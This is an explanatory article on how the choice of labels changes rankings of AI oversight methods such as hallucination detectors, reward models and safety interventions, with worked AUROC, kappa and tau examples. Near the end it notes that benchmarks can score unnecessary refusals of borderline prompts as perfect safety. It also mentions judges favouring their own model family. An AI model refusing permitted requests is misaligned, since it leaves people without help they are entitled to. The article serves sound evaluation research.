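# How the choice of labeling procedure changes which oversight method looks best

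## Oversight methods, labels and rankings

An oversight method is any technique for spotting or reducing bad behavior by an AI system. Researchers compare these methods by scoring them against labels, which are judgments of individual outputs, and the method that ranks first can depend on how the labels are produced. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) compares six detectors of false answers on one language model's replies to one set of questions. A detector called eRank ranks first when the replies are labeled by their word overlap with a reference answer, but another called semantic entropy ranks first when a second language model labels them.

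### What the labels mark

Detectors are the simplest case. A detector takes a model's output or internal activity and returns a number that should rise with the chance that something is wrong. Hallucination detectors look for false statements that a model presents as fact, and lie detectors look for dishonest statements. *Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) proposed semantic entropy, which samples several answers to the same question, groups those that mean the same thing, and measures how widely the probability spreads over the groups. Ten samples that all mean "Paris" give an entropy near zero, while a mixture of Paris, Rome and London gives a high entropy, which suggests that the model is guessing. eRank instead estimates how many dimensions the model's hidden representations effectively occupy. To score either detector, a researcher needs every answer labeled right or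 wrong.

A reward model grades responses, and developers train chatbots to get high grades. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard form, in which the model gives each response a number r, and the predicted probability that response 1 beats response 2 is exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂)). Only the difference between the two numbers matters, and a lead of one point corresponds to a 73% chance of winning. The label marks one response as better than the alternatives, and the reward model is counted as correct when it gives that response the highest number. Most RewardBench 2 questions have four responses, only one of which is right, so random guessing scores 25% on them.

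Safety interventions, such as extra training or a patch to the model's weights, change a model or the system around it so that it produces fewer harmful responses. A labeler marks each response as harmful or not, and the score compares the share of harmful responses with and without the intervention. Competing detectors all judge the same responses, but each intervention produces its own, so the labeler reads different text for each method.

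### Where labels come from

The label source is whatever assigns the verdict: a reference-similarity metric, an LLM judge (a language model prompted to give a verdict), a group of human raters, or an automatic correctness check. The labeling procedure is the label source together with its instructions, threshold and rule for combining verdicts. The construct is the property the label should capture, such as factual error, intent to deceive, or usable harmful content.

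Reference-similarity metrics need no judgment at labeling time, so they take few resources to run. The best known in this field is ROUGE-L, which Lin designed in *ROUGE* for grading summaries. It finds the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both the answer and the reference, allowing gaps. Recall is the length of that sequence divided by the number of words in the reference, and precision is the same length divided by the number of words in the answer. Detector researchers usually use the F1 score, the harmonic mean of the two, which equals twice the shared length divided by the total number of words in both texts. Kuhn and colleagues counted an answer as correct when this score exceeded 0.3, and many later papers kept the rule.

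*The Illusion of Progress* gives an example of the rule mislabeling a correct answer. The question is when *Pride and Prejudice* was written, and the reference answer is "1813". The model replies, "Pride and Prejudice was written by Jane Austen and published in 1813." Only one of the twelve words matches, so recall is 1/1, precision is 1/12, and F1 is 2/13, or 0.15. The rule therefore labels the answer a hallucination. With a one-word reference, any answer of six or more words fails, even a correct one, because its F1 is at most 2/7, or 0.29. The rule can just as easily pass a wrong answer. "23 episodes" shares one of its two words with the reference "24 episodes", so it scores 0.5 and passes.

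This was less of a problem in Lin's setting. The summarization contests for which Lin reports results weighted the score so heavily toward recall that precision had almost no effect, and on recall alone the Jane Austen answer gets a perfect 1. The F1 version penalizes length, which lowers the score when a model gives long answers and the answer key is short. For Mistral on NQ-Open, a set of real search questions, *The Illusion of Progress* reports that 7.8% of answers were correct by the ROUGE rule and 39.0% by an LLM judge.

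Other metrics compare meanings instead of words. BERTScore uses a small language model to turn each word into a vector, pairs each word with its closest counterpart in the other text, and averages the similarities. The result is still a score on a continuous scale, so someone has to choose a cutoff. In *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025) found published ROUGE-L cutoffs ranging from 0.1 to 1.0.

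An LLM judge reads the output and returns a verdict in words or numbers. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) describes the common forms. The judge picks the better of two responses, grades a single response from 1 to 10, or does either with a reference solution provided. The paper's prompt for comparing two responses tells the judge to consider helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail. It also tells the judge to disregard the responses' length and order, explain its verdict briefly, and end with a fixed code for A, B or a tie. Even with the instruction to disregard order, the GPT-4 of 2023 gave the same verdict only 65% of the time when two deliberately similar answers were swapped. The wording and contents of the prompt also matter a good deal. On a small set of math questions, the same judge accepted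 a wrong answer in 14 of 20 trials with the default prompt, and in 3 of 20 with a reference solution added.

For factual questions, the prompt is usually simpler. The judge in *The Illusion of Progress* sees the question, the reference answer, the model's answer and a few worked examples, and replies "correct", "incorrect" or "refuse". Researchers then choose how to count refusals. *The Illusion of Progress* counts them as hallucinations. *CHORD* (2026), which introduces a newer hallucination detector, uses nearly the same three categories but groups refusals with correct answers, on the grounds that admitting uncertainty is different from asserting something false. Both choices are defensible, but they give the same answer opposite labels. In one setting, *The Illusion of Progress* counted 924 refusals among the model Llama's answers to 4,150 questions, so this choice determines more than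 a fifth of the labels there. Some procedures also use a threshold. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) describes earlier work in which a judge rated an answer's consistency with the reference from 0 to 100, and anything above 70 counted as accurate.

Changing an LLM judge's instructions does not always change what its labels measure. In *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026) gave 13 judges definitions of safety that differed from the judges' existing tendencies, and found that the judges were generally unlikely to change their verdicts. A researcher who puts a new definition of harm in the prompt may therefore get labels that still reflect the judge's existing tendencies.

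Human raters also work from instructions, which vary more than the term "human evaluation" suggests. Santilli and colleagues asked raters whether a proposed answer was equivalent to the reference answer, and told them not to use their own knowledge or look anything up. If the reference is wrong, a careful rater will mark a true answer as wrong. By contrast, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) encouraged raters to check claims on the internet for *HelpSteer3-Preference*, a large set of human preference labels for training reward models.

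Labeling procedures also differ in how they combine ratings when raters disagree. The simplest rule is a majority vote, as in *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (2025), where three doctoral students rechecked 50 benchmark comparisons and their majority matched the benchmark's label 98% of the time. Wang and colleagues used a finer scale, from −3 (the first response is much better) to +3 (the second is much better), with three to five raters per item. They kept the three ratings closest to one another, discarded the item if those three differed by more than two points, and rounded the average. Suppose three raters give +1, +1 and −1. A majority vote would pick the second response, but the averaging rule gives 0.33, which rounds to a tie, and ties were left out of the training data.

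Automatic correctness checks avoid opinion where the task allows them. For example, a short program can check whether a response follows an instruction to avoid the letter "u". Few constructs can be checked this way, and a single benchmark often has to mix label sources. In RewardBench 2, programs label the instruction-following items, two LLM judges label the factual items and must agree, and rubrics plus human checking label the safety items. The overall score is an unweighted average over the benchmark's six domains, so a reward model's rank depends on several labeling procedures at once.

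### Measuring methods and measuring agreement

The usual score for a detector is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that the detector gives a randomly chosen bad output a higher score than a randomly chosen good one. Random guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect detector gets 1. Suppose a detector scores five answers 0.9, 0.7, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, and the labels mark the first and third as wrong. Two wrong answers and three right ones make six pairs. The detector scores the wrong answer higher in five of them (all but 0.6 against 0.7), so its AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. If a different labeler marks the third answer as right, the only remaining wrong answer has the highest score, so the AUROC rises to 1 even though the detector's scores haven't changed.

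Cohen's kappa measures how well two labelers agree on single items, with a correction for the agreement that chance alone would produce. If p is the observed share of agreement and c is the share to expect from two labelers who hand out their verdicts at random but at their usual rates, kappa is (p − c) / (1 − c). The correction is large when one verdict dominates. *Dual-Adversarial Safety Alignment* (2026), which presents a safety training method, supplies the numbers for an example. Llama Guard, a model built to classify unsafe text, and a judge based on a DeepSeek model both labeled 400 responses from the trained system:

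| | Judge: unsafe | Judge: safe |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard: unsafe | 36 | 26 |
| Llama Guard: safe | 13 | 325 |

Llama Guard and the judge agree on 361 of 400 responses, or 90%. But Llama Guard marks 84.5% of the responses safe and the judge 87.75%, so random verdicts at those rates would agree 76% of the time. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is (0.9025 − 0.7605) / (1 − 0.7605), or about 0.59. That is decent agreement, but much weaker than 90% sounds. Papers often cite the raw figure. *Alignment-Weighted DPO* (2026), for instance, defends its choice of GPT-4o as safety judge by citing earlier findings of about 80% agreement with humans.

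Kendall's tau measures how closely two sets of labels agree on the order of the methods, which neither kind of agreement on items measures. In *How to Evaluate Your Question Answering System Every Day*, Breck, Burger and colleagues give the standard calculation, which is to count the pairs of methods that both rankings order alike, subtract the pairs that they order oppositely, and divide by the total number of pairs. Tau runs from −1 (reversed order) to 1 (identical order).

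With word-overlap labels, four of the six detectors from the opening case rank, from best to worst, as eRank, semantic entropy, length-normalized entropy and LogDet. With the LLM judge's labels, the order is semantic entropy, eRank, length-normalized entropy and LogDet. Five of the six possible pairs are in the same order in both rankings and one is reversed, so tau is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. With all six detectors, tau is 0.47. Swapping the bottom two of these four methods instead would also have given 0.67, but would have mattered little to someone choosing a detector. Because tau counts all swaps equally, it should be reported alongside the top-ranked method under each set of labels.

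Breck and colleagues built a program that marked answers by their overlap with a human-written key, and used it to rank 41 entries in a 1999 question-answering competition. The official ranking used three human judges per question. Kendall's tau between the two rankings was 0.920, which means that about 33 of the 820 pairs of entries were in the opposite order. Rankings based on a single human judge had an average tau of 0.956 with the official ranking.

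### Three effects of new labels

New labels can move every method's score while leaving the order alone. Kuhn and colleagues tested this in their original paper. They scored semantic entropy and a baseline, length-normalized entropy, which skips the grouping by meaning and adjusts for answer length, under several definitions of a correct answer:

| Question set | Correct if | Share correct | AUROC, semantic entropy | AUROC, length-normalized entropy |
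|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | ROUGE-L above 0.3 | 50.6% | 0.828 | 0.802 |
| TriviaQA | ROUGE-L above 0.5 | 45.6% | 0.835 | 0.810 |
| TriviaQA | exact match | 39.4% | 0.828 | 0.808 |
| CoQA | ROUGE-L above 0.3 | 82.4% | 0.767 | 0.753 |
| CoQA | ROUGE-L above 0.5 | 76.6% | 0.738 | 0.729 |
| CoQA | exact match | 64.6% | 0.675 | 0.673 |

On CoQA, both detectors lose about 0.08 to 0.09 between the loosest and the strictest rule, and semantic entropy stays ahead throughout. *FUSE* (2026) reports a similar result on questions about images, where an uncertainty method beats its baselines at every ROUGE-L threshold tested. These checks are useful but less demanding than they look, because all of the rules compare wording with a reference and penalize correct answers for being wordy. A detector that benefits from this penalty will therefore benefit under every rule.

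Changing only the labeling procedure can also make two methods trade places, which is called a rank reversal. This can happen even when the comparison is just between a model with an intervention and the same model without it. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) evaluates a patch that restores safe behavior in models after further training, and labels responses by the majority verdict of three LLM judges. On some of the smaller models, relabeling the same responses with a single judge switches the patch's measured effect between helpful and harmful. All three judges gave the same label on only 22.4% of items.

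New labels can also leave the ranking unchanged but make it less certain. In the last row of the table, semantic entropy's lead has shrunk to 0.002, and a new sample of questions might well erase it. Better labels can also make a ranking less certain because they cost more, so the same budget covers fewer responses. An unsafe rate of 12% measured on 400 responses has a margin of error of about 3 percentage points. If the budget for human raters covers only 100 responses, the margin grows to about 6 points, and two interventions that were distinguishable may no longer be.

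Only one of these effects, a rank reversal, changes which method looks best. A general drop in scores still matters to anyone deciding whether a detector is good enough to deploy. Wider uncertainty matters because it can be mistaken for a reversal. Two methods whose scores differ by 0.002 will often swap places when the labels change, but they would often have swapped under the old labels too if the set of questions had been new.

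## When labeling errors reorder methods

Even a fairly accurate labeler can rank the wrong method first if its mistakes are related to the methods being compared. If the mistakes are unrelated to the methods, a labeler can make many of them without changing which method ranks first. Related mistakes affect comparisons of detectors and interventions in different ways.

### Errors unrelated to the scores

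Suppose a labeler sorts a model's answers into good and bad, with some errors. Let a be the share of answers labeled bad that are actually good, and b the share of answers labeled good that are actually bad. Suppose also that, among answers of the same true class, the labeler's errors are unrelated to the detector's scores. The bad answers it mislabels then have the same distribution of scores as the bad answers it labels correctly. The labeler can still label far too many answers bad or far too many good.

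The measured AUROC depends on pairs made up of one answer labeled bad and one labeled good. Write A for the AUROC that perfect labels would give. Every such pair belongs to one of four cases:

| The pair | How often | Chance that the answer labeled bad scores higher |
|---|---|---|
| Both labels right | (1 − a)(1 − b) | A |
| Both answers really bad | (1 − a)b | 1/2 |
| Both answers really good | a(1 − b) | 1/2 |
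| Both labels wrong | ab | 1 − A |

When both answers belong to the same class, there is no real difference for the detector to find, so either one is equally likely to score higher. When both labels are wrong, the detector's successes count as failures. Multiplying each chance by its frequency and adding the four rows gives

measured AUROC = 1/2 + (1 − a − b) × (A − 1/2).

With a = 0.2 and b = 0.1, detectors with true AUROCs of 0.80 and 0.70 have measured AUROCs of 0.71 and 0.64. Both scores shrink toward 0.5 and the gap narrows, but the better detector stays ahead. The multiplier depends only on the labels, so it is the same for every detector, and the order holds as long as a + b is below 1. If a + b equals 1, the labels carry no information and every detector scores 0.5. If a + b is above 1, bad answers are more common among those labeled good than among those labeled bad, and the ranking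 reverses.

Santilli and colleagues reach the same condition in different notation and call the measured AUROC "unbiased" in this case. It is unbiased only in the sense that it preserves the order of the detectors. Their scores still shrink, however many answers the labeler reads. An earlier paper, *Weakly Supervised AUC Optimization* (Xie, Liu and colleagues, 2023), proved the linear relation for training, where it implies that a detector with the best possible AUROC on the contaminated labels also has the best possible true AUROC. *On Symmetric Losses for Learning from Corrupted Labels* (2019) credits Menon and colleagues with first showing this in 2015.

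The shrinkage can be severe even when the labeler is accurate. *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2025) derives a version for labels that flip at random with probability p, assuming equal numbers of good and bad answers. In that case, a true AUROC of A is measured as A × (1 − 2p) + p, so flipping 5% of labels lowers a detector's AUROC from 0.90 to 0.86. The drop is larger if only 100 of 1,000 answers are bad. The same 5% error rate then puts 45 good answers among the 140 labeled bad, so a is 0.32, while b is less than 0.01. The detector's measured AUROC falls to 0.77, and its lead over any rival shrinks by a third. A researcher would need roughly twice as many answers to tell the detector and a rival apart as reliably as with perfect labels.

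The guarantee also holds only on average. In any one round of labeling, random mistakes may fall on answers that favor one detector over another. Ielanskyi and colleagues estimated how much a detector's measured AUROC varies with the choice of model, prompt and sample when a single LLM judge does the labeling. The standard deviation reached 0.04 in some settings, which is larger than many published leads of one detector over another.

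### Mutual bias

The derivation fails when the labeler's mistakes and the detector's scores depend on the same feature. Santilli and colleagues call this mutual bias, and their main example is answer length. One simple detector multiplies the probabilities that the model assigned to each word of its answer and treats a low product as a sign of uncertainty. Each probability is below 1, so long answers tend to get low products whether or not they are true. When a correct but wordy answer fails a ROUGE-L threshold, the labeler marks it wrong, and the evaluation counts the detector's flag as correct.

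In a hypothetical set of 100 answers, 25 are short and true, 25 are long and true, 25 are short and false, and 25 are long and false. The labeler is correct on every answer except the long true ones, which it marks as false, much as the ROUGE rule does when the reference is a single word. It therefore labels 75 answers bad, 25 of them wrongly, and labels only the 25 short true answers good.

On these labels, a useless detector can beat a useful one. The first detector only checks whether an answer is long and breaks ties at random. Length is unrelated to truth here, so the detector's true AUROC is 0.5. But every answer labeled good is short and two thirds of those labeled bad are long, so its measured AUROC is 0.83. The second detector has a true AUROC of 0.80, and its scores are unrelated to length, so the shrinkage formula applies with a = 1/3 and b = 0. Its measured AUROC is 0.70, which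 is 13 points below the first detector's.

Much of this inflation comes from pairs in which both answers are actually good, but the longer one is labeled bad and the shorter one good. A detector that ignores length agrees with the labels on about half of these pairs, while the length detector agrees with them on all.

A detector's measured AUROC is too high if the detector tends to be confident about answers the labeler wrongly accepts and uncertain about answers the labeler wrongly rejects, and too low if the pattern is reversed. Santilli and colleagues give unusual vocabulary as another possible source of bias. Rare words can raise a model's uncertainty and also reduce an answer's overlap with the reference, so a detector might be scored as correct for flagging answers that are merely phrased oddly. They argue that because a detector does not normally see the labels, any link between its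 scores and the labeler's errors must come from something in the question or the answer that affects both. A detector trained on labels from the same source is an exception, because it can learn the labeler's mistakes directly.

Santilli and colleagues write that any mutual bias skews AUROC rankings, and their experiments on answer length show large changes in order. Their proof supports a slightly weaker claim, that the error in a measured AUROC depends on the detector, which makes a reversal possible. Two detectors switch order only if the difference between their errors exceeds the true gap between them. Two detectors that rely on length to the same degree will both look better than they are, but may well stay in the right order.

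Ielanskyi and colleagues similarly describe the distortion as growing with the share of mislabeled answers and with the difference between a detector's performance on those answers and on the rest. But their formula assumes that a detector orders pairs from the same true class at random, so it understates mutual bias of the kind in the example, where it would give the length detector 0.67 instead of 0.83.

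*Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (2016) gives conditions under which maximizing AUROC still leads to the best possible detector, even when labeling errors depend on the answer. This is more reassuring for training a detector than for comparing two imperfect ones, because AUROC on the flawed labels can still rank those two in the wrong order.

Mutual bias can also arise when the same model serves as the judge and as part of the detector. Suppose the model that groups answers for semantic entropy cannot distinguish "23 episodes" from "24 episodes". It will put both in one group, which makes the answering model appear confident. If it also judges correctness and the reference is "24 episodes", it will accept "23 episodes" as correct. The evaluation then counts the detector's low uncertainty score on a wrong answer as a success. Santilli and colleagues raise this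 possibility as a limitation of LLM judges, though they expect the effect to be modest because such errors are fairly rare. In their experiments, they used different models to group the answers and to judge them.

Using a different model as the judge reduces this risk but may not remove it, since models often fail on the same items. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) compared 32 judges with human labels on three sets of questions about what follows from a text. All 32 judges disagreed with the human label on 38, 8 and 4 items in the three sets. If their errors had been independent, the expected number of such items would have been far below one in each set. This shows that a second judge from another company is weaker evidence than it seems, but it does not prove that the models share a flaw, because some of those items may be hard or have bad human labels.

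### Errors that differ between methods

Labeling errors distort the harm rates of safety interventions in another way. Let TPR, the true positive rate, be the share of harmful responses that the labeler marks as harmful, and let FPR, the false positive rate, be the share of harmless ones that it marks as harmful. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, give the rate that the labeler will report on average:

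measured rate = TPR × true rate + FPR × (1 − true rate).

If the labeler has the same TPR and FPR on two interventions, the measured difference between them equals the true difference multiplied by TPR − FPR. This multiplier, known as Youden's J, scales the difference just as 1 − a − b did for detectors. As long as it is positive, labeling errors shrink the difference but don't change which intervention ranks higher.

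Simulations with random label errors mostly test this benign case. *XL-SafetyBench* (2026), a safety benchmark that covers several countries, reran its model ranking 1,000 times, randomly flipping labels at rates based on how often labelers had disagreed. The rankings barely changed, with an average rank correlation between 0.933 and 0.975 across settings, where 1 means an identical order. The paper cautions that this does not rule out systematic bias.

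A comparison is systematically biased when the labeler's error rates differ between methods, which is called differential error. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example with two systems whose true harm rate is 0.5 and a judge that is right on 80% of each system's responses. The judge reports a harm rate of 0.46 for the first system and 0.60 for the second. Those figures imply that it flags 76% of harmful responses (TPR) and 16% of harmless ones (FPR) from the first system, against 90% and 30% from the second. The two systems are equally safe but appear to differ by 14 percentage points.

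Differential error can also make a successful intervention look harmful. Suppose that researchers collect 400 responses before an intervention and 400 after it:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Truly harmful responses | 100 (25%) | 80 (20%) |
| Harmful responses flagged | 80 (TPR 0.80) | 72 (TPR 0.90) |
| Harmless responses flagged | 15 of 300 (FPR 0.05) | 48 of 320 (FPR 0.15) |
| Measured harm rate | 24% | 30% |
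| Judge's accuracy | 91% | 86% |

The intervention cut harm by a fifth, but the judge's labels show an increase of a quarter. The judge is right on 89% of the 800 responses, so it would not look alarming in a validation table. This could happen if the intervention taught the model to explain its refusals at length and the judge sometimes misclassified a discussion of danger as help with it.

*Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (Crayton, 2026) shows that the error in a comparison between two conditions equals the difference between their net errors, where net error is false alarms minus misses, as a share of all responses. Before the intervention, the judge has 15 false alarms and 20 misses, a net error of −1.25 points. Afterwards it has 48 false alarms and 8 misses, a net error of +10 points. The comparison is therefore off by 11.25 points, which turns a true fall of 5 points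 into an apparent rise of 6.25. Crayton notes that epidemiologists call this problem differential misclassification, and cites work on it going back to 1954.

### Evidence that error rates differ

Chouldechova and colleagues collect several cases from published safety tests. In one, a rule-based labeler and a GPT-4 judge both often marked Claude 2.1's distinctive style of safe response as harmful, but rarely made this mistake on other models. Another study found that measured harm rates fell as responses got longer. Extra text at the end of a harmful response seldom makes it harmless, so Chouldechova and colleagues suspect that the judge's error rate changes with length. If so, an intervention could change its measured score just by changing the length of responses.

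The choice of labeler also reversed which of two models looked more harmful. A rule-based labeler gave harm rates of 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a ChatGPT judge gave 64% and 36%. If both labelers are meant to capture the same kind of harm, at least one must be making very different errors on the two models.

Crayton measured differential error directly. Six models answered questions about nonexistent films, cities and scientists under six prompt conditions, and an automatic pipeline flagged responses that made unsupported claims. On a balanced sample of 288 responses, the pipeline had an F1 score of 0.916 against the labels of a separate LLM rater, but its false positive rate ranged from 2.6% to 33.3% across conditions. Those two rates were calculated from only 38 and 21 responses, respectively, and a statistical test could not rule out equal rates across the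 conditions.

The stronger evidence comes from a second sample, in which the rater labeled the same 300 combinations of model and question under several follow-up prompts. A prompt that expressed confidence in the model's knowledge raised unsupported claims by 9.3 points over a neutral prompt according to the pipeline, but by only 2.3 points according to the rater, which is compatible with no effect. Two other comparisons kept their direction, and none reversed. Because the sample compares prompts and uses an LLM as the reference, it is weak evidence of how often safety interventions would change rank. But it shows that a scorer's errors can produce most of an apparent effect even when its overall score is good.

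LLM judges may also treat systems differently because they resemble some of them. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025), in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, warn that judges' preference for their own outputs can distort model comparisons. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) tested judges that could not credit a correct answer to a question they got wrong themselves, so models more accurate than the judge looked worse than they were. The results also suggested that judges favored models from their own family relative to others. The paper recommends using known answers to measure each judge's error rate on each model.

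Collecting more labels does not fix this kind of error. In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, Han and Kim (2026) had five LLM judges compare pairs of chatbot responses on which human users had already voted. Across nine chatbots, Kendall's tau between a judge's ranking and the human one ranged from 0.17 to 0.89. Han and Kim then measured how many verdicts each judge needed to reliably pick the chatbot that humans preferred, using 23 pairs of chatbots with a clear gap in the human votes. Two judges did so with 25 verdicts on all but one pair. The other three failed on 6, 8 and 16 of the pairs with up to 100 verdicts each, though more verdicts would have helped if their mistakes had been random.

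A human vote is a preference, not a fact about quality, so these disagreements are not necessarily errors. They also show how hard it is to identify systematic error from a ranking alone. For each of the five judges, Han and Kim found that random disagreement at the observed rate could plausibly have produced a tau as low as the one they measured. Only a breakdown by developer revealed a pattern. One judge, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, favored Anthropic's systems much more than the human voters did, and all five judges rated systems from Mistral and Alibaba lower than the voters did.

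### What overall accuracy can guarantee

A judge's overall accuracy can show which of two methods has the lower harm rate only if the measured gap between them is wide enough. Each wrong label changes the count of harmful responses by one, so a judge that errs on 10% of the responses in each of two conditions can shift the difference between them by at most 20 points. If the measured gap is wider than that, the order is right, apart from sampling error. For narrower gaps, researchers need the judge's TPR and FPR for each method separately. With the 80% accuracy in Chouldechova and colleagues' example, two systems that both have a true harm rate of 0.5 could measure as far apart as 0.30 and 0.70.

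Even the accuracy figure depends on which responses the researchers check. Crayton's pipeline had an F1 score of 0.916 on the balanced sample but only 0.669 on a sample deliberately weighted toward difficult cases. A judge validated on easy responses may therefore be much less reliable on the borderline ones that an intervention produces.

### Comparable quantities and valid measurement

The formula for measured rates assumes that both methods' true rates are rates of the same thing. Chouldechova and colleagues make this a separate condition, which they call conceptual coherence. Their analogy is a medical trial that compares two-year survival under a new treatment with three-year survival under the old one, which is meaningless even if both numbers are accurate.

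Counting rules can cause the same mistake in safety evaluations. Suppose a model gives a harmful response to each test prompt 5% of the time. If researchers sample one response per prompt, the measured rate is 5%. If they sample ten and count the prompt as a failure when any of them is harmful, the rate is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. An intervention tested under the first rule would look far better than a baseline tested under the second, even if it did nothing. Chouldechova and colleagues found a published comparison in which one rate was based on a single response per prompt and the other on the best of 392.

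Their other condition is measurement validity, which means that the reported number has to be a good estimate of what the researchers set out to measure. Differential error is one way to violate it, and a poor choice of prompts is another. In a widely used set of 160 "harmful" prompts, Chouldechova and colleagues found questions such as how paid subscriptions work on adult websites. They also checked the ten prompts about political activities against the policy they were supposed to violate. Answering would clearly violate the policy for one prompt and clearly not for two, and the other seven were borderline. A model that answers all ten gets a harm rate of 100% in this category, and an intervention that makes it refuse them all gets a perfect score, even though most of those refusals may be unnecessary.

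The two conditions are enough for a meaningful comparison of rates, but both depend on a written definition of harm, which Chouldechova and colleagues found that studies seldom provide. A definition can be precise without being good. Their deliberately absurd example is a rule that a response is unsafe if it contains the word "hibiscus", which a labeler could apply without error. But without any definition, a judge's TPR and FPR have no fixed meaning, because nobody has said which responses it should flag.

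## Hallucination detectors under text-overlap labels and LLM judges

Hallucination detectors make it easy to test how much labels matter. Researchers can keep a model's answers and the detectors' scores fixed, change only the answers' labels, and see whether the ranking of the detectors changes. *The Illusion of Progress*, the source of the opening example, does this for six detectors.

### How the six detectors work

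Perplexity, length-normalized entropy and semantic entropy all start from the probabilities that the model assigned to its own words. If an answer has L tokens (words or pieces of words) with probabilities p₁ to p_L, then

perplexity = exp(−(1/L) × Σ log pᵢ).

An answer whose tokens all had a probability of 0.8 has a perplexity of 1.25, however long it is. Higher perplexity means the model was less sure of its wording. Length-normalized entropy averages the logarithm of perplexity over several sampled answers. Semantic entropy also uses several samples but groups them by meaning before computing entropy.

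LogDet, Eigenscore and eRank are computed from hidden states, the vectors of numbers that the model computes for each token. The eigenvalues of the vectors' covariance matrix describe how widely the vectors spread in different directions. LogDet adds up the logarithms of the eigenvalues for a single answer. Eigenscore does a similar calculation across several sampled answers, so it rises when the samples differ. eRank divides each eigenvalue by the sum of all the eigenvalues to get its share p_k, then computes exp(−Σ p_k log p_k). The result is 4 for four equal eigenvalues and close to 1 when one eigenvalue dominates.

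### Two rankings of the same answers

The experiment used two models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, and three question sets: NQ-Open (3,610 questions), SQuAD (4,150) and TriviaQA (3,842). Each model gave one answer for labeling and ten more varied samples for the detectors that need them. One set of labels came from ROUGE-L with the usual cutoff of 0.3, and the other from GPT-4o-mini acting as a judge. These are the AUROCs on NQ-Open, with each detector's rank in parentheses:

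| Detector | Mistral, ROUGE | Mistral, judge | Llama, ROUGE | Llama, judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| eRank | 0.925 (1) | 0.678 (2) | 0.825 (1) | 0.632 (4) |
| Eigenscore | 0.873 (2) | 0.669 (3) | 0.816 (2) | 0.686 (3) |
| Perplexity | 0.852 (3) | 0.584 (5) | 0.709 (4) | 0.700 (2) |
| Semantic entropy | 0.836 (4) | 0.729 (1) | 0.778 (3) | 0.742 (1) |
| Length-normalized entropy | 0.718 (5) | 0.645 (4) | 0.521 (5) | 0.605 (5) |
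| LogDet | 0.628 (6) | 0.508 (6) | 0.511 (6) | 0.515 (6) |

For both models, eRank ranks first under ROUGE and semantic entropy ranks first under the judge. Kendall's tau between the two rankings is 0.47 for Mistral and 0.33 for Llama. With this many questions, the standard error of each AUROC is about 0.01, so the choice of questions is very unlikely to explain the change in the top method.

The paper's headline result is a 45.9% drop for perplexity, whose score with Mistral fell from 0.852 to 0.584. That percentage divides the loss by the lower score, and dividing by the original ROUGE score gives 31.5%. Neither percentage is very informative, because a detector that guesses at random scores 0.5 rather than 0. Perplexity's advantage over guessing fell from 0.352 to 0.084, a loss of about three quarters.

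The leader also changed in most of the other settings:

| Model and question set | Best under ROUGE | Best under the judge | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, NQ-Open | eRank | Semantic entropy | 0.33 |
| Llama, SQuAD | eRank | Semantic entropy | 0.33 |
| Llama, TriviaQA | Semantic entropy | Semantic entropy | 0.73 |
| Mistral, NQ-Open | eRank | Semantic entropy | 0.47 |
| Mistral, SQuAD | Eigenscore | Semantic entropy | 0.73 |
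| Mistral, TriviaQA | eRank | Semantic entropy | 0 |

Semantic entropy led every comparison under the judge when the prompts contained no examples, as in all the results above. When the researchers added five example questions with short answers to the prompt, perplexity led for Llama on NQ-Open and SQuAD under both ROUGE and the judge. For Mistral, eRank still led under ROUGE and semantic entropy under the judge on all three question sets.

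A likely reason for the difference is that the examples led Llama to answer in the style of the reference answers. With the examples, ROUGE and the judge labeled almost the same share of Llama's NQ-Open answers correct (28.1% and 29.2%), whereas the shares for Mistral remained far apart (20.9% and 35.8%). ROUGE and the judge may still have labeled different Llama answers correct, but the pattern suggests that reversals are less likely when a model's answers look like the reference answers.

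### Answer length

The researchers also tested a "detector" that only measures answer length. Under ROUGE labels, it beat all six real detectors in five of the six settings without examples, and scored 0.934 for Mistral on NQ-Open. Under the judge's labels, it scored between 0.62 and 0.69 and never came first.

This makes eRank's success under ROUGE look like a case of mutual bias. Its scores correlate with answer length at 0.80 for Mistral and 0.76 for Llama. Eigenscore's correlations are higher (0.89 and 0.83), and semantic entropy's are lower (0.63 and 0.44). Part of eRank's correlation with length comes from how it is computed. If the calculation uses one vector per token, the score, which is the effective number of dimensions, can't exceed the number of tokens, so a two-token answer can't score above 2.

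eRank's high score also fits badly with the theory behind it. *The Illusion of Progress* suggests that a low eRank may be a sign of hallucination, because the model's representation has collapsed into a few dimensions. But long answers have a high eRank, and ROUGE labels long answers as hallucinations. An AUROC of 0.925 on those labels is therefore almost certainly due to high values of eRank predicting a "hallucination" label, which is the reverse of the theory.

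A repetition test shows that the ROUGE scores have little to do with truth. Duplicating sentences in Mistral's answers made the answers longer without adding any claims, yet the measured AUROC on NQ-Open rose from 0.852 with no repetition to 0.964 with four repetitions.

Santilli and colleagues found similar changes in a broader experiment with eight detection methods, four models, four question sets and seven ways of labeling answers. They asked the models for "a single brief but complete sentence", so even a correct answer was usually longer than the reference. The methods' ranking changed with the label source, and the methods that moved most were perplexity, the probability of the whole answer, and classifiers trained on hidden states. Baselines that only counted tokens or characters were competitive when the labels came from word overlap or embedding similarity, but came last with labels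 from a large LLM judge or from AlignScore, a smaller model trained to check whether one text is consistent with another.

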